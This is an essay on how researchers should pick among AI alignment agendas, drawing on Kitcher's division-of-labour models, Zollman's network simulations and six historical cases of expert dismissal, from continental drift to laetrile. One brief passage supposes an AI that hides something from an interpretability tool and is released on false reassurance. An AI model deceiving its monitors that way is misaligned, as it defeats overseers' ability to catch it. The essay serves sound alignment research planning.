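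Later philosophers looked for signs of promise that don't depend on past success. Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, points out that such signs can be poor evidence that a theory is true. Most testable theories are false, for example, but testability is still a good reason to work on one, because researchers learn something even if it fails the test. A fact that the theory can't explain is evidence against it, but it also gives researchers a problem to solve.

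Neglect can also be a reason to work on an unlikely approach. In 1980 nearly all researchers thought that excess acid caused peptic ulcers, and almost nobody was studying whether bacteria did. Fleisher supposes that the bacterial theory deserved a credence of about 15% at the time. The lack of interest was some evidence against the theory, since others had presumably judged it unlikely, but it was also a reason to join the few people working on it. Fleisher limits this to theories that are still live options, meaning that there is some evidence for them or someone has an answer to the evidence against them. Flat-earthers also think they have such an answer, so a researcher still has to judge the arguments.

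Duerr and Fischer treat the choice as an investment, weighing what a project might teach and how likely it is to do so against the resources it requires. The best investments are informative whatever the result. Before physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012, they expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether it confirmed the particle or ruled it out. An alignment experiment can also be informative either way, even if most experts expect a negative result.

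Šešelja and Straßer (2014), in *Epistemic justification in the context of pursuit*, look for "potential coherence", which means that an idea could come to explain a lot, that its parts could support each other without contradiction, and that it comes with a programme for further work. They want science to keep undeveloped alternatives in reserve because accepted theories sometimes collapse. Alignment also needs backups, although one that takes twenty years to develop may not be ready when the main method fails.

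Jamie Shaw doubts that anyone can apply such criteria reliably. Following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, he argues that we judge an idea's promise by what we currently believe, but the idea may overturn those beliefs if it succeeds. Galileo's research fitted badly with the accepted knowledge of his day and would have scored poorly. If his case is typical, we can recognise promise only in retrospect. *What Should We Do in Science?*, an essay on which research deserves support, discusses this argument and replies that we can often predict that research will answer a question even when we can't predict the answer. Nobody knows whether fusion power will be commercially useful, but we can expect the big fusion experiments to help us find out.

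The reply is a stronger defense of agendas with decisive experiments than of embedded agency, where even supporters might struggle to say what result would show they were wrong. The same essay also quotes a definition by Šešelja and co-authors, on which pursuing an idea is rational if it serves a given set of goals. A failed test serves the goal of knowledge whenever it comes, but it serves the goal of making AI safe only if it redirects people or money before dangerous systems arrive.

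### What one more researcher adds

Kitcher (1990) argues in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that the distinction between believing a theory and pursuing it isn't enough to explain why anyone should work on the less likely theory. Someone who only wants to hold true beliefs has no reason to do so, because working on a theory that is probably false will probably produce more false beliefs. Working on the less likely theory becomes reasonable for someone who wants the whole community to succeed and can see that enough others are already working on the more likely one.

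He imagines a community of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build toy models. Each chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use them, and, in his words, "They are still working on the problem." Each chose sensibly, but the community would have done better to put a few people on the models.

To work out how many, Kitcher needs a formula for how a method's chance of success grows with the number of people using it. One of his candidates, with k written as the inverse of his, is

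chance of success with n researchers = p × (1 − e^(−n/k))

Here p is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited researchers, and k measures how many people it takes to make use of that chance. With k = 50, fifty people achieve about 63% of p and 150 achieve 95%. One more person then adds

p × e^(−n/k) × (1 − e^(−1/k))

A favoured agenda might have p = 0.4 and 300 people, and a doubted one p = 0.05 and 10 people. If k is 50 for both, one more person raises the favoured agenda's chance of success by about 0.00002 (1 in 50,000) and the doubted agenda's by about 0.0008 (1 in 1,200). The increase is about forty times larger for the doubted agenda, even though it would be only one-eighth as likely to succeed if both had unlimited staff. The table shows how the comparison changes with other numbers.

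| Change to the example | Gain to the favoured agenda | Gain to the doubted agenda | Doubted gain ÷ favoured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00002 | 0.0008 | 41 |
| Doubted agenda has 100 people | 0.00002 | 0.00013 | 7 |
| Doubted agenda has p = 0.01 | 0.00002 | 0.00016 | 8 |
| Doubted agenda has p = 0.001 | 0.00002 | 0.000016 | 0.8 |
| k = 100 for both | 0.0002 | 0.00045 | 2.3 |
| k = 300 for both | 0.0005 | 0.00016 | 0.3 |

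The doubted agenda keeps its advantage until its p falls below about 0.12%, or until k rises above about 140 for both agendas. Raising k for the favoured agenda alone never reverses the result, because its gain from the next person peaks at about 0.0005, when k is 300. So someone who recommends the favoured agenda has to argue that the doubted one is nearly hopeless or that a few extra people wouldn't make much progress on it. Arguing that the favoured agenda still has plenty left to do isn't enough.

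The number of people working on an approach also matters, but estimates of it are poor. Arb Research estimates that 10 to 100 people work on guaranteed-safe AI, a range that covers both of the table's first two rows, which differ by a factor of six.

Kitcher also works out the best division of the whole community. With N researchers in all, the number who should work on the favoured method is

N/2 + (k/2) × ln(p₁/p₂)

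where p₁ and p₂ are the two values of p. For the 310 people in the original example, that puts about 207 on the favoured agenda and 103 on the doubted one. The chance that one of them succeeds is then 43.7%, compared with 40.8% for the actual split and 39.9% if everyone joins the favourite. The gain is worth having if the stakes are high, but it is only three percentage points, and it requires moving nearly a hundred people.

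These totals rely on Kitcher's simplifying assumption that the two methods can't both succeed. If they can succeed independently, and a second success adds nothing, some of the doubted agenda's successes are wasted. The next person is then worth about 25 times more on that agenda, instead of 41.

The shape of the curve matters more. In the formula above, the earliest researchers contribute the most. Kitcher considers another curve, on which progress is slow until a method has a critical mass of people, then speeds up, and finally levels off. If both agendas need 400 people to reach their full potential on this curve, the next person adds almost sixty times more to the favoured agenda than to the doubted one. The doubted agenda's eleventh member accomplishes very little because eleven people are far short of a critical mass.

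The curve that describes an alignment agenda depends partly on the kind of work involved. A mathematician with a good idea about embedded agency might need nobody else, which fits the first curve. Guaranteed-safe AI needs a world model, a specification and a verifier that work together, so a handful of people could finish one component and still be far from a usable system. Nobody has estimated k for either agenda, so a researcher using the model has to guess it from how much small teams have achieved so far.

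### Who would join the smaller group?

Even when a community would benefit from dividing its labour, someone has to work on the less promising method. Kitcher shows that selfish scientists may do so when high-minded ones wouldn't. In his example, everyone wants a prize for finding the structure of the molecule, and everyone using the winning method has an equal chance of getting it. As more people join the favoured method, each person's chance of the prize shrinks, until a scientist does better by switching. If each method's chance of success rises quickly as people join, the scientists end up divided roughly in proportion to p₁ and p₂.

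This doesn't work in the original example with k = 50. A researcher in the favoured agenda has about a 0.13% chance of the prize (0.4 divided among 300), while the eleventh researcher in the doubted agenda would have about 0.09%. A prize-seeker would therefore stay, even though switching would do about forty times more for the community. With k = 5, the eleventh researcher's chance would be about 0.4%, so a prize-seeker would switch. Ambition can therefore draw researchers to a neglected agenda when a small team has a good chance of finishing the work.

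Scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens explains this rule as a way of distributing researchers so that society benefits as much as possible. It is especially suitable when only the first success matters. For example, if one team has measured a constant, a second team that measures it a week later adds little, so paying many teams to pursue the same measurement is wasteful. As Fleisher summarises the argument, a researcher has a better chance of being first with a less popular hypothesis.

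Alignment fits that condition less well. A second method for detecting deception would still be valuable after the first, because it might catch what the first misses. Rewarding only the first success would give researchers too little incentive to develop such a backup.

Researchers who care mainly about the outcome don't need a prize to switch agendas because, as Fleisher notes, they can treat a bad division of labour as a reason to switch. But if the agenda needs a critical mass of researchers, one person who switches alone achieves little. Kitcher's solution is a laboratory director who brings a whole group along. By the same logic, a funder who wanted to give a doubted agenda a fair trial might do better to pay for one large team than to make small grants to people scattered over several agendas.

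### How sharing results can end research too early

Communities can also abandon a good method because everyone sees the same bad luck. Zollman (2007) studied this with a computer simulation adapted from two economists. Researchers choose between an old method whose success rate they all know and a new one that may be better or worse. The simulation repeats these steps:

1. Each researcher uses whichever method currently seems better to them.
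2. Those who use the new method see how often it succeeds.
3. They share their results with the people they are connected to.
4. Everyone updates their belief by Bayes' rule, using their own results and the ones they have received.

Researchers learn nothing new from the old method's results, because everyone already knows its success rate. If every researcher switches to the old method, they stop getting evidence about the new one, and if they were wrong to abandon it, they will never find out.

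An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. The old method succeeds half the time. The new one succeeds 60% of the time, but the researchers know only that its rate is either 60% or 40%. Three of five researchers initially think the new method is probably better, with credences of 55%, 60% and 65%. The other two have credences of 30% and 40%. The three optimists try the new method ten times each and get 6, 4 and 3 successes, or 13 out of 30. A method that succeeds 60% of the time would do that badly or worse in about 5% of such trials.

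If everyone sees all thirty trials, the evidence divides each researcher's odds by about five. The most optimistic researcher falls from 65% to 27%, and all five go back to the old method and never return to the better one.

Now suppose the same five people are in a ring, where each hears only from two neighbours, and the researcher with 6 successes is between the two sceptics. The sceptics used the old method and have no results to report on the new one, so this researcher sees only the 6 successes and becomes more confident in the new method, going from 55% to 73%. The other two optimists give up, but this one runs another ten trials. Those trials will probably go better, since the new method really is better, and the neighbours will hear about them.

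In Zollman's simulations, groups whose members knew less about each other's results were in some contexts more reliable, but they were also slower to reach the right answer. The simulated researchers don't copy each other's opinions or bow to pressure, so a group can converge too early even if every member reasons perfectly from honestly reported data.

However, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) varies the model's parameters and finds that sparse communication helps only in a narrow range where the problem is hard because there are few researchers, each collects little data, and the two methods are almost equally good. With more researchers or more data, a run of bad luck rarely misleads the whole group, and full communication gets everyone to the right answer faster.

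The model gives researchers in agent foundations no good reason to keep results from each other. The field resembles that narrow range in having few researchers and very little data, but the model also needs repeated trials that everyone can score as a success or a failure. Research on embedded agency hardly ever produces those, so nobody can estimate the model's parameters for the field. Ignoring other people's results can also slow researchers down. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) describes simulations in the same tradition in which researchers who discounted their neighbours' evidence took longer to find the truth.

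A more robust idea is that groups do better if they keep several options open for a while before they agree. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that this is why stubborn individuals, noisy communication, sparse networks and many other arrangements help. A field can therefore publish everything and still avoid early agreement if a few people keep testing the unpopular method. They shouldn't do so forever, though. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2023) warn that the same mechanisms do harm when they stop a community from agreeing quickly on a theory that works.

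### Reasons to stay with the favourite

The simplest objection to joining a doubted agenda is that its chance of success may be far below 5%. People who say "5%" often mean "very unlikely", and they might say the same of a 0.1% chance. With k = 50, the break-even point is about 0.12%, so the agenda is worth joining at 5% but not at 0.1%. Twenty weak rejections can lower the probability well below the break-even point if they are independent, but not if they are strongly correlated. An agenda that is impossible in principle has no chance of success, so it isn't worth joining however neglected it is.

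Short timelines reduce p further. If a method needs fifteen years and there is only a 20% chance of having that long, a 5% chance of success falls to 1%. That alone leaves the doubted agenda about eight times ahead in the original example, assuming the favoured agenda will be ready in time. But if k is 100 instead of 50, the favoured agenda is ahead by about two to one. Someone who is unsure about both timelines and k shouldn't put much weight on the factor of forty.

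Kitcher has a second model, for choosing between rival theories, that makes the cost of waiting explicit. The community can put everyone on the likelier theory now, or divide its efforts until the evidence settles the matter. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of the two theories and add up to 1, dividing is better when

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

In this model, p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems if enough people work on it. Everyone working on the right theory from the start is worth u₁, and everyone working on the wrong one is worth −u₁. Settling the matter correctly after a period of division is worth u₂, which is less than u₁. If the theories' probabilities are 51% and 49%, the expected value of everyone working on the more probable one is only 2% of u₁, so dividing the work is almost always better. At 85% and 15%, Fleisher's figures for the ulcer theories,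 that value is 70% of u₁, so dividing is better only if the true theory is very likely to overcome its problems and the delay loses little value. Kitcher designed the model for closely matched theories, and it gives much less support to working on long shots than his example of the chemists does.

Talent is also scarce, and both of Kitcher's models treat researchers as interchangeable, but someone with ten years' experience of interpretability may be close to useless at formal verification. Still, in the original example, they would have to be about forty times more productive in the favoured agenda to make up for the crowding there, which is a lot even for a specialist. However, the favoured agenda is so crowded that other agendas can easily beat it too. A third agenda with p = 0.2 and 50 people would gain about 0.0015 from the next researcher, nearly twice as much as the doubted one. A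 newcomer should therefore compare all the available agendas, and the best choice will often be a moderately promising one that isn't yet crowded.

All of these calculations require values for p and k, which Shaw doubts anyone can supply. In *Feyerabend's well-ordered science* (2018), he argues that the models of Kitcher and Strevens assume we can predict the content of future research. As far as he knows, Zollman's don't. He proposes distributing research funding by lottery. Kitcher calls his probabilities an idealisation of the rough judgments that scientists already make, such as that too many people are using one method. That defence is reasonable for a judgment like "this agenda is overcrowded", but much weaker for a precise ratio such as 41, which falls to 0.8 if one guess is lowered from 5% to 0.1%.

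Kitcher also assumes that everyone can tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a method that fails does no damage beyond the wasted effort. In alignment, a weak method can appear to work. If an interpretability tool finds nothing wrong with an AI that is hiding something, a company might release that AI when it would otherwise have held it back.

Suppose such a misleading result does as much harm as a real success would do good. An agenda with a 5% chance of success then does more harm than good if more than about one in nineteen of its failures mislead people. For an agenda with a 40% chance, more than two thirds of the failures would have to be misleading. Doubted agendas are therefore much more exposed to this problem, because they are more likely to fail.

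Adding researchers to a doubted approach can make false reassurance less likely, because specialists often find a method's flaws, as Google DeepMind's team did with sparse autoencoders. A newcomer who tries to disprove the approach's claims makes a real success more likely and lowers the risk that anyone relies on a false one.

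## Six dismissals from the history of science, three mistaken and three correct

The weight a researcher should give an expert rejection depends mainly on how often experts reject ideas that later turn out to work. People who argue about this usually cite history, with supporters of an unpopular agenda mentioning continental drift and its critics mentioning cold fusion. Most experts wrongly rejected continental drift (at least in the United States), neural networks, and the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. They correctly rejected cold fusion, polywater (a supposed new form of water), and laetrile as a cancer remedy. Several of these cases are more complicated than people make them sound in arguments.

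### Continental drift

In the early twentieth century, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since drifted apart. He cited coastlines that fit together, similar fossils and rock formations on continents an ocean apart, and signs that some places had once had very different climates.

The older explanation of the Earth's surface was failing at the same time. Most geologists had believed that the Earth shrank as it cooled, wrinkling its crust into mountains and causing some old land to collapse and become sea floor. But folded rocks in the Alps and the Appalachians implied impossibly large shrinkage. Gravity measurements indicated that mountains float on denser material, so continents couldn't sink to become sea floor. Physicists also found that radioactive elements heat the Earth from inside, which removed the reason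 to think it was steadily cooling.

Geologists debated Wegener's theory of continental drift through the 1920s, and the Americans among them were especially hostile. The usual explanation, which Inside Science repeats, is that Wegener couldn't say what moved the continents. The historian Naomi Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, calls this explanation false, because geologists had several mechanisms to choose from. Reginald Daly at Harvard thought continents slid downhill over a glassy layer. John Joly, an Irish geologist, suggested that radioactive heat periodically melted the layer underneath, so small forces could push the continents along. Arthur Holmes in Britain proposed the mechanism that is now accepted, in which slow convection currents in the hot rock below carry the continents. Many geologists read Holmes and thought he had found the cause, but American opposition didn't soften.

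Oreskes shows that mechanisms were available, but geologists could still doubt them. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener himself suggested were far too weak, and nobody in 1930 could observe convection deep in the Earth. Pellegrini (2019) quotes a more moderate account, in which geologists lacked a convincing mechanism and could not easily test the idea with the techniques they had. That would justify suspending judgment, but not concluding that the continents had stayed put, since the fossils still needed explaining.

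Oreskes argues that American geologists were hostile to drift because of methods and assumptions they already relied on. They valued weighing several hypotheses side by side, and they thought Wegener had started with his answer and then looked for support. American surveyors had also predicted gravity across the country very precisely by assuming that the crust has the same depth everywhere and varies only in density. Drifting continents would have squeezed the crust to different thicknesses, and the Americans preferred to keep an assumption that had worked so well. Geologists also inferred past climates from fossils by assuming that the present is a good guide to the past, and drift threatened that assumption too.

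In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis offered another explanation of the fossils, that narrow land bridges had once joined the continents and later sunk. Many geologists accepted the bridges, although the only evidence for them was the fossils they were supposed to explain. In 1937 Alexander du Toit, a South African, published a thorough survey of the evidence for drift, but it had little effect in North America.

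The opposition was never unanimous. Daly, Joly, Holmes and du Toit, all prominent scientists, did not join it, and Europeans were more receptive than Americans. Historians have often credited a 1926 symposium of petroleum geologists with turning Americans against Wegener. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes this, partly because Americans had discussed drift extensively before the symposium. It also argues that the papers given there were not good enough to justify rejecting every theory of moving continents.

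New instruments reopened the question. In the 1950s two British groups measured the magnetism of old rocks, which records the direction of the magnetic pole when the rocks formed. By the end of the decade, comparisons between India and Australia suggested that the continents had moved. Harry Hess then proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outward. Geophysicists already knew that the Earth's magnetic field sometimes reverses, so Lawrence Morley, and independently Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews, predicted that the sea floor should carry parallel stripes of normal and reversed magnetism. The US Navy had paid for large sea-floor surveys for military reasons, and by 1966 scientists had found the stripes in the data. Plate tectonics followed in 1967 and 1968.

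About forty years had passed since the first big debates. As Vickers points out, instruments can now measure the continents' movement. The dissenters of the 1930s were right and had quite good evidence, but they didn't win the argument until other people collected a different kind of evidence.

### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a machine from the late 1950s, was an early neural network. A grid of light sensors fed a layer of detectors through fixed connections. An output unit multiplied each detector's signal by an adjustable weight, added the results and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. Rosenblatt showed that if any setting of the weights could solve a task, his training procedure would find one in a finite number of steps.

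Some tasks have no such setting. The simplest is "exclusive or", in which the unit should fire when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ. The unit then has to satisfy three conditions:

- With both inputs off, it stays silent, so 0 ≤ θ.
- With either input on alone, it fires, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ.
- With both on, it stays silent, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

The middle condition makes w₁ + w₂ greater than 2θ, and 2θ is at least θ because θ isn't negative. That contradicts the last condition. An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It fires only when both inputs are on, and then sends the output unit a signal strong enough to cancel them.

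Researchers knew about this limitation by 1961. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proved much more general results about networks with one layer of adjustable weights. For example, such a network can tell whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even only if at least one of its detectors is connected to every point. That defeats the purpose of combining many small, local observations.

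They also proved that a perceptron whose detectors each cover only a small patch can't determine whether a shape is in one piece. Their proof uses four long shapes that differ only at their ends. The first is in two pieces. Changing its left end joins the pieces, and so does changing its right end, but changing both ends leaves it in two pieces. No detector covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the output unit's total add up. If each change alone raises the total enough to make the unit fire, both together raise it further, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the last shape as connected.

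These proofs don't cover networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" about those networks, and said that confirming or rejecting this judgment was an important research problem. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) shows that people later conflated the proof with the guess, and the book became known as the proof that neural networks weren't worth pursuing.

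Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in a 1970 review that Minsky and Papert had treated a "temporary handhold" as the final structure. Perceptron researchers had studied the simple version first because it was tractable, but their real interest was networks with more layers and feedback. Block also denied that the two tasks were a fair test of a model of human perception, because people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots.

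However, the critics had some evidence for their view. Researchers knew that a network with enough layers could compute any logical function, but nobody had a reliable rule for training one. Rosenblatt listed this among his unsolved problems in 1962. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford worked on it for years before moving to signal processing around 1965. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". A group at the Stanford Research Institute switched to robotics after its funding ran out in 1966. By the time *Perceptrons* appeared, most of the people who might have answered it had left the field after failing to train multilayer networks, the approach Minsky and Papert thought wouldn't work.

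Olazaran puts less weight on these failures. He argues that each side could interpret the same results in its own favor, and that the dispute ended when one side had more allies and resources, including most of the research money. He documents well how researchers came to treat an opinion as a finding. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, leaders of the rival approach based on manipulating symbols, even counted the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for their own, although the consensus against neural networks had helped to produce that absence.

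But Olazaran also assumes that one side's technical superiority is always a result of winning and never the reason for it, so we can't use his history to judge whether the critics had the better argument in 1969. Not knowing how to train multilayer networks was a real obstacle, regardless of who had funding. Papert objected to simple versions of the story, and in *One AI or Many?* he described the standard history as a romance with "fairytale resonances".

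Researchers revived the approach in the 1980s with backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. It works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each weight contributed, then adjusts all the weights slightly. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986, seventeen years after *Perceptrons*. Minsky and Papert had wondered whether someone would find a powerful theorem guaranteeing that deep networks learn. Backpropagation has no general guarantee like Rosenblatt's, but it works well enough that companies use it to train today's leading AI models.

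### Bacteria and ulcers

In the usual account, one bad study stopped research on bacteria and ulcers for decades. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people. He had used a stain that doesn't show spiral bacteria properly, although he cited a 1940 paper in which Freedberg and Barron pointed out that a silver stain worked better. Philosophers used the story as a real example of what happens in Zollman's simulations.

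Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether research on the bacterial hypothesis was still active enough for Palmer to have stopped it. They searched 162 English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of ulcers. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and one of those discussed them in any detail, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a word built from it. Doctors had largely dropped the bacterial hypothesis before Palmer published.

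Word counts can lag behind opinion. *Quantifying Evidence for Competing Biomedical Hypotheses using Large Language Models* found that a simple count of terms appearing together didn't link ulcers more strongly to bacteria than to stress until 2001, years after doctors had accepted the bacterial explanation. But such a lag would make a declining hypothesis look more popular than it was, so it gives no reason to doubt Radomski and colleagues' result. A better reason for caution is that most of the papers they studied were American, and they didn't look at research in languages other than English.

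Doctors had some good reasons for losing interest. Early in the century Fenton Turck blamed one kind of bacterium and Edward Rosenow another, but later researchers couldn't reproduce either result. Rosenow thought the infection started in places such as the teeth and tonsils, and he recommended surgically removing the infected tissue, which was dangerous and impractical. Meanwhile surgeons found that cutting the nerve that controls stomach acid helped many patients. Others blamed stress, especially after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War.

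Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, re-examined the hypothesis as it stood in the 1950s. According to Radomski and colleagues, Šešelja and Straßer argued that it was still worth pursuing then because researchers had the means to answer each major objection. Even so, doctors may have been right to doubt it. The failed replications counted against two particular bacteria, but much less against bacteria nobody had tried. The community's mistake was to leave almost no one investigating the hypothesis.

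Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in a stomach sample in 1979, and Barry Marshall, a trainee doctor, joined him in 1981. They couldn't grow the bacteria until a busy laboratory left a culture in the incubator over the Easter weekend of 1982. In a study of 100 patients, all 13 with ulcers of the duodenum, just below the stomach, had the bacterium. *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) reports that many gastroenterologists found the idea that it caused ulcers preposterous. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected Marshall's paper for its 1983 meeting, though it accepted 59 of the 67 submitted.

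But bacteriologists quickly accepted that the bacterium lived in human stomachs, and there was some basis for doubting that it caused ulcers. Most infected people never get an ulcer, so the bacterium might have been infecting stomachs that were already damaged. Marshall drank a culture to prove his point. His stomach became inflamed, but he didn't develop an ulcer, and the inflammation cleared up without treatment.

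Treatment trials supplied better evidence. In one trial of 100 patients, ulcers came back within a year in 84% of those who were still infected and in 21% of those who weren't. Critics replied that bismuth, one of the drugs in the trial, might heal ulcers directly. An Austrian group then tested antibiotics without bismuth. Ulcers returned in 2% of the patients who took them with an acid-reducing drug and in 85% of those who took only the acid-reducing drug.

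In February 1994, eleven years after Warren and Marshall's first report, a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients infected with H. pylori. Researchers had spent much of that time on trials that answered reasonable objections. The older view that acid causes ulcers was also partly right. In a Dutch study, adding an acid inhibitor to the antibiotics raised the cure rate from 83% to 98%.

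### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The current drove deuterium into a piece of palladium, and they reported more heat than chemical reactions could explain.

Physicists objected that deuterium nuclei repel each other far too strongly to fuse at room temperature. They also objected that Fleischmann and Pons had reported far too little radiation. About half of ordinary deuterium fusions release a neutron, so each watt of fusion heat should come with nearly a trillion neutrons per second, enough to endanger anyone in the room.

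Laboratories around the world tried the experiment within weeks. Groups at the California Institute of Technology, MIT and Harwell in Britain found no fusion. Georgia Tech announced that it had detected neutrons and withdrew the claim days later, after discovering that its detector responded to heat. In November 1989 a panel for the US Department of Energy concluded that the evidence wasn't persuasive. It opposed a special research programme but was sympathetic to modest support for well-designed experiments.

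A small group of researchers kept working on cold fusion, and the department reviewed the subject again in 2004. Its reviewers were about evenly split on whether the experiments produced excess heat, but two thirds of those who commented on the evidence for nuclear reactions didn't find it conclusive. The department said the conclusions were much the same as in 1989, and nearly all the reviewers favoured funding good individual proposals. In both reviews, the reviewers judged whether to believe cold fusion separately from whether anyone should work on it.

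Google acted on that distinction in 2015 by funding a group of academic laboratories to re-examine cold fusion. The group reported in 2019 that it had found no evidence for the original claims but had identified several questions worth further study, according to GPS Daily's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates*.

One of those laboratories, led by Curtis Berlinguette at the University of British Columbia, published a positive result in *Nature* in August 2025. His team built a small particle accelerator that fires deuterium nuclei into a palladium target, where some of them fuse with deuterium already inside. An electrochemical cell on the other side of the target then loads more deuterium into the metal. *Electrochemically-enhanced nuclear fusion of deuterium*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that this extra loading raised the fusion rate by about 15%.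 The team measured neutrons, a direct product of fusion, rather than relying on heat.

The result supports one part of the 1989 idea, that electrochemistry can pack deuterium into palladium densely enough to affect fusion. It doesn't support the claim of fusion at room temperature without an accelerator. Philip Ball, in *Has the case for fusion gone cold*, notes that the apparatus already produces fusion through high-energy collisions and that the extra deuterium just makes collisions more likely. The apparatus is also not a power source, since Nature Asia gives its output as about a billionth of a watt for 15 watts of input. The experts' verdict on Fleischmann and Pons still holds, but the people who went back to check it found something useful.

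### Polywater and laetrile

In the early 1960s the Soviet chemist Nikolai Fedyakin condensed water vapour in hair-thin glass tubes and obtained a liquid that was thicker than water, froze at a lower temperature and boiled at a higher one. Boris Deryagin, a well-known physical chemist in Moscow, took over the research. In 1969 an American group reported that the liquid's infrared spectrum matched no known substance and proposed that the water molecules had linked into a polymer, which they called polywater.

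Many mainstream chemists took polywater seriously, and laboratories published hundreds of papers on it, so experts never dismissed it as a group. Sceptics suspected contamination, and asked why the oceans hadn't turned into polywater if it was more stable than ordinary water. Supporters answered that water condensed from vapour should be pure, but its purity was hard to check because the tubes yielded so little.

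In 1970, Denis Rousseau and Sergio Porto used better chemical analysis to show that polywater contained plenty of impurities, including sodium and chlorine. Rousseau later showed that its infrared spectrum closely resembled that of his own sweat. In 1973, Deryagin himself reported that the strange properties disappeared when the water was clean. His report came about eleven years after the first experiments, but only around four years after American laboratories became excited about polywater.

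Laetrile had much less scientific support and lasted longer. It is a form of amygdalin, a compound from apricot kernels that can release cyanide in the body. From the 1950s onward, its promoters claimed that it poisoned cancer cells and spared healthy ones. Cancer specialists found no good evidence for this. A California Medical Association commission looked at 44 patients in 1953 and reported no benefit.

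The main scientific dissent came from Kanematsu Sugiura, a respected researcher at the Sloan Kettering Institute in New York. In the 1970s he found that mice given amygdalin had fewer secondary tumours in their lungs. The effect disappeared in later experiments where the people examining the mice didn't know which had received the drug.

By then patients had made laetrile a political issue, and more than twenty American states legalised it. The National Cancer Institute wrote to hundreds of thousands of doctors and other health workers asking for cases in which it had helped. An estimated 70,000 Americans had tried it, but the institute received only 93 cases, and its reviewers found signs of tumour shrinkage in six. With 70,000 users, six such cases might easily have come from misdiagnosis or other treatment, though they would have looked impressive on their own.

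The institute then sponsored a clinical trial in which Charles Moertel and colleagues gave 178 patients the drug together with the diet, enzymes and vitamins that its promoters recommended. *A clinical trial of amygdalin (Laetrile) in the treatment of human cancer* (1982) reported no substantial benefit in tumour growth, symptoms or survival, and several patients had blood cyanide levels approaching the lethal range. The trial had no untreated group, so it couldn't have ruled out a very small benefit. But promoters had claimed a large one, which should have been obvious in 178 people.

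### Comparing the six

| Case | Main objections | Did the effect shrink as tests improved? | What settled it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental drift | Conflict with accepted theory and method; disputed mechanism | No, new kinds of evidence supported it | Magnetic stripes on the sea floor | About 40 years |
| Neural networks | Extrapolation from single-layer networks; failure to train deeper ones | No, results improved with better training | Backpropagation | 17 years |
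| Ulcer bacteria | Failed tests of other bacteria; success of acid treatments | Early results did; Warren and Marshall's grew stronger | Antibiotic trials | 11 years after the 1983 report |
| Cold fusion | Failed tests; no mechanism; missing neutrons | Yes | Failed replications | Months for most physicists |
| Polywater | Conflict with theory; suspected contamination | Yes | Chemical analysis | About 11 years |
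| Laetrile | No reliable evidence; failed tests | Yes | Trial of 178 patients | About 30 years |

The objection that a claim lacks a mechanism is a poor guide to whether the critics are right. Geologists raised it against continental drift and were wrong, while physicists raised it against cold fusion and were right. The objection is stronger when the effect would contradict established theory, as cold fusion did in 1989, than when nobody has yet worked out how the effect could happen.

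Critics of neural networks went wrong by extrapolating from a limited version. The same mistake contributed to the dismissal of the ulcer hypothesis, because Turck and Rosenow had tested the wrong bacteria. None of the correct dismissals in the table depended on such extrapolation. Some objections to interpretability and formal verification do, and the 1970s dispute over proofs of computer programs was partly about whether success on small programs would carry over to large ones. Critics who have shown that the current version of an approach fails still have to explain why a better version would also fail.

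Negative results are more useful, but only if the test would have detected the effect. Suppose a researcher gives the ulcer hypothesis a 20% chance, and a bad stain misses the bacteria in 95% of infected samples. A negative result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 and lowers the estimate only to about 19%. If the stain instead detected the bacteria in 95% of infected samples, a negative result would lower the estimate to about 1%. Examining 1,180 people doesn't help much if the same flaw affects every sample. The neutron measurements of 1989 were a much better test, because fusion on the scale that Fleischmann and Pons claimed would have overwhelmed the detectors.

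The column on shrinking effects best separates the mistaken dismissals from the correct ones, but someone using it at the time would have reached the wrong conclusions. By 1950 the evidence for ulcer bacteria had shrunk because other researchers had failed to reproduce it. By 1968 the best neural network groups had spent years failing to make progress with deeper networks. By 1940 the case for continental drift had stalled. The pattern is clear now because we know which later experiments to include.

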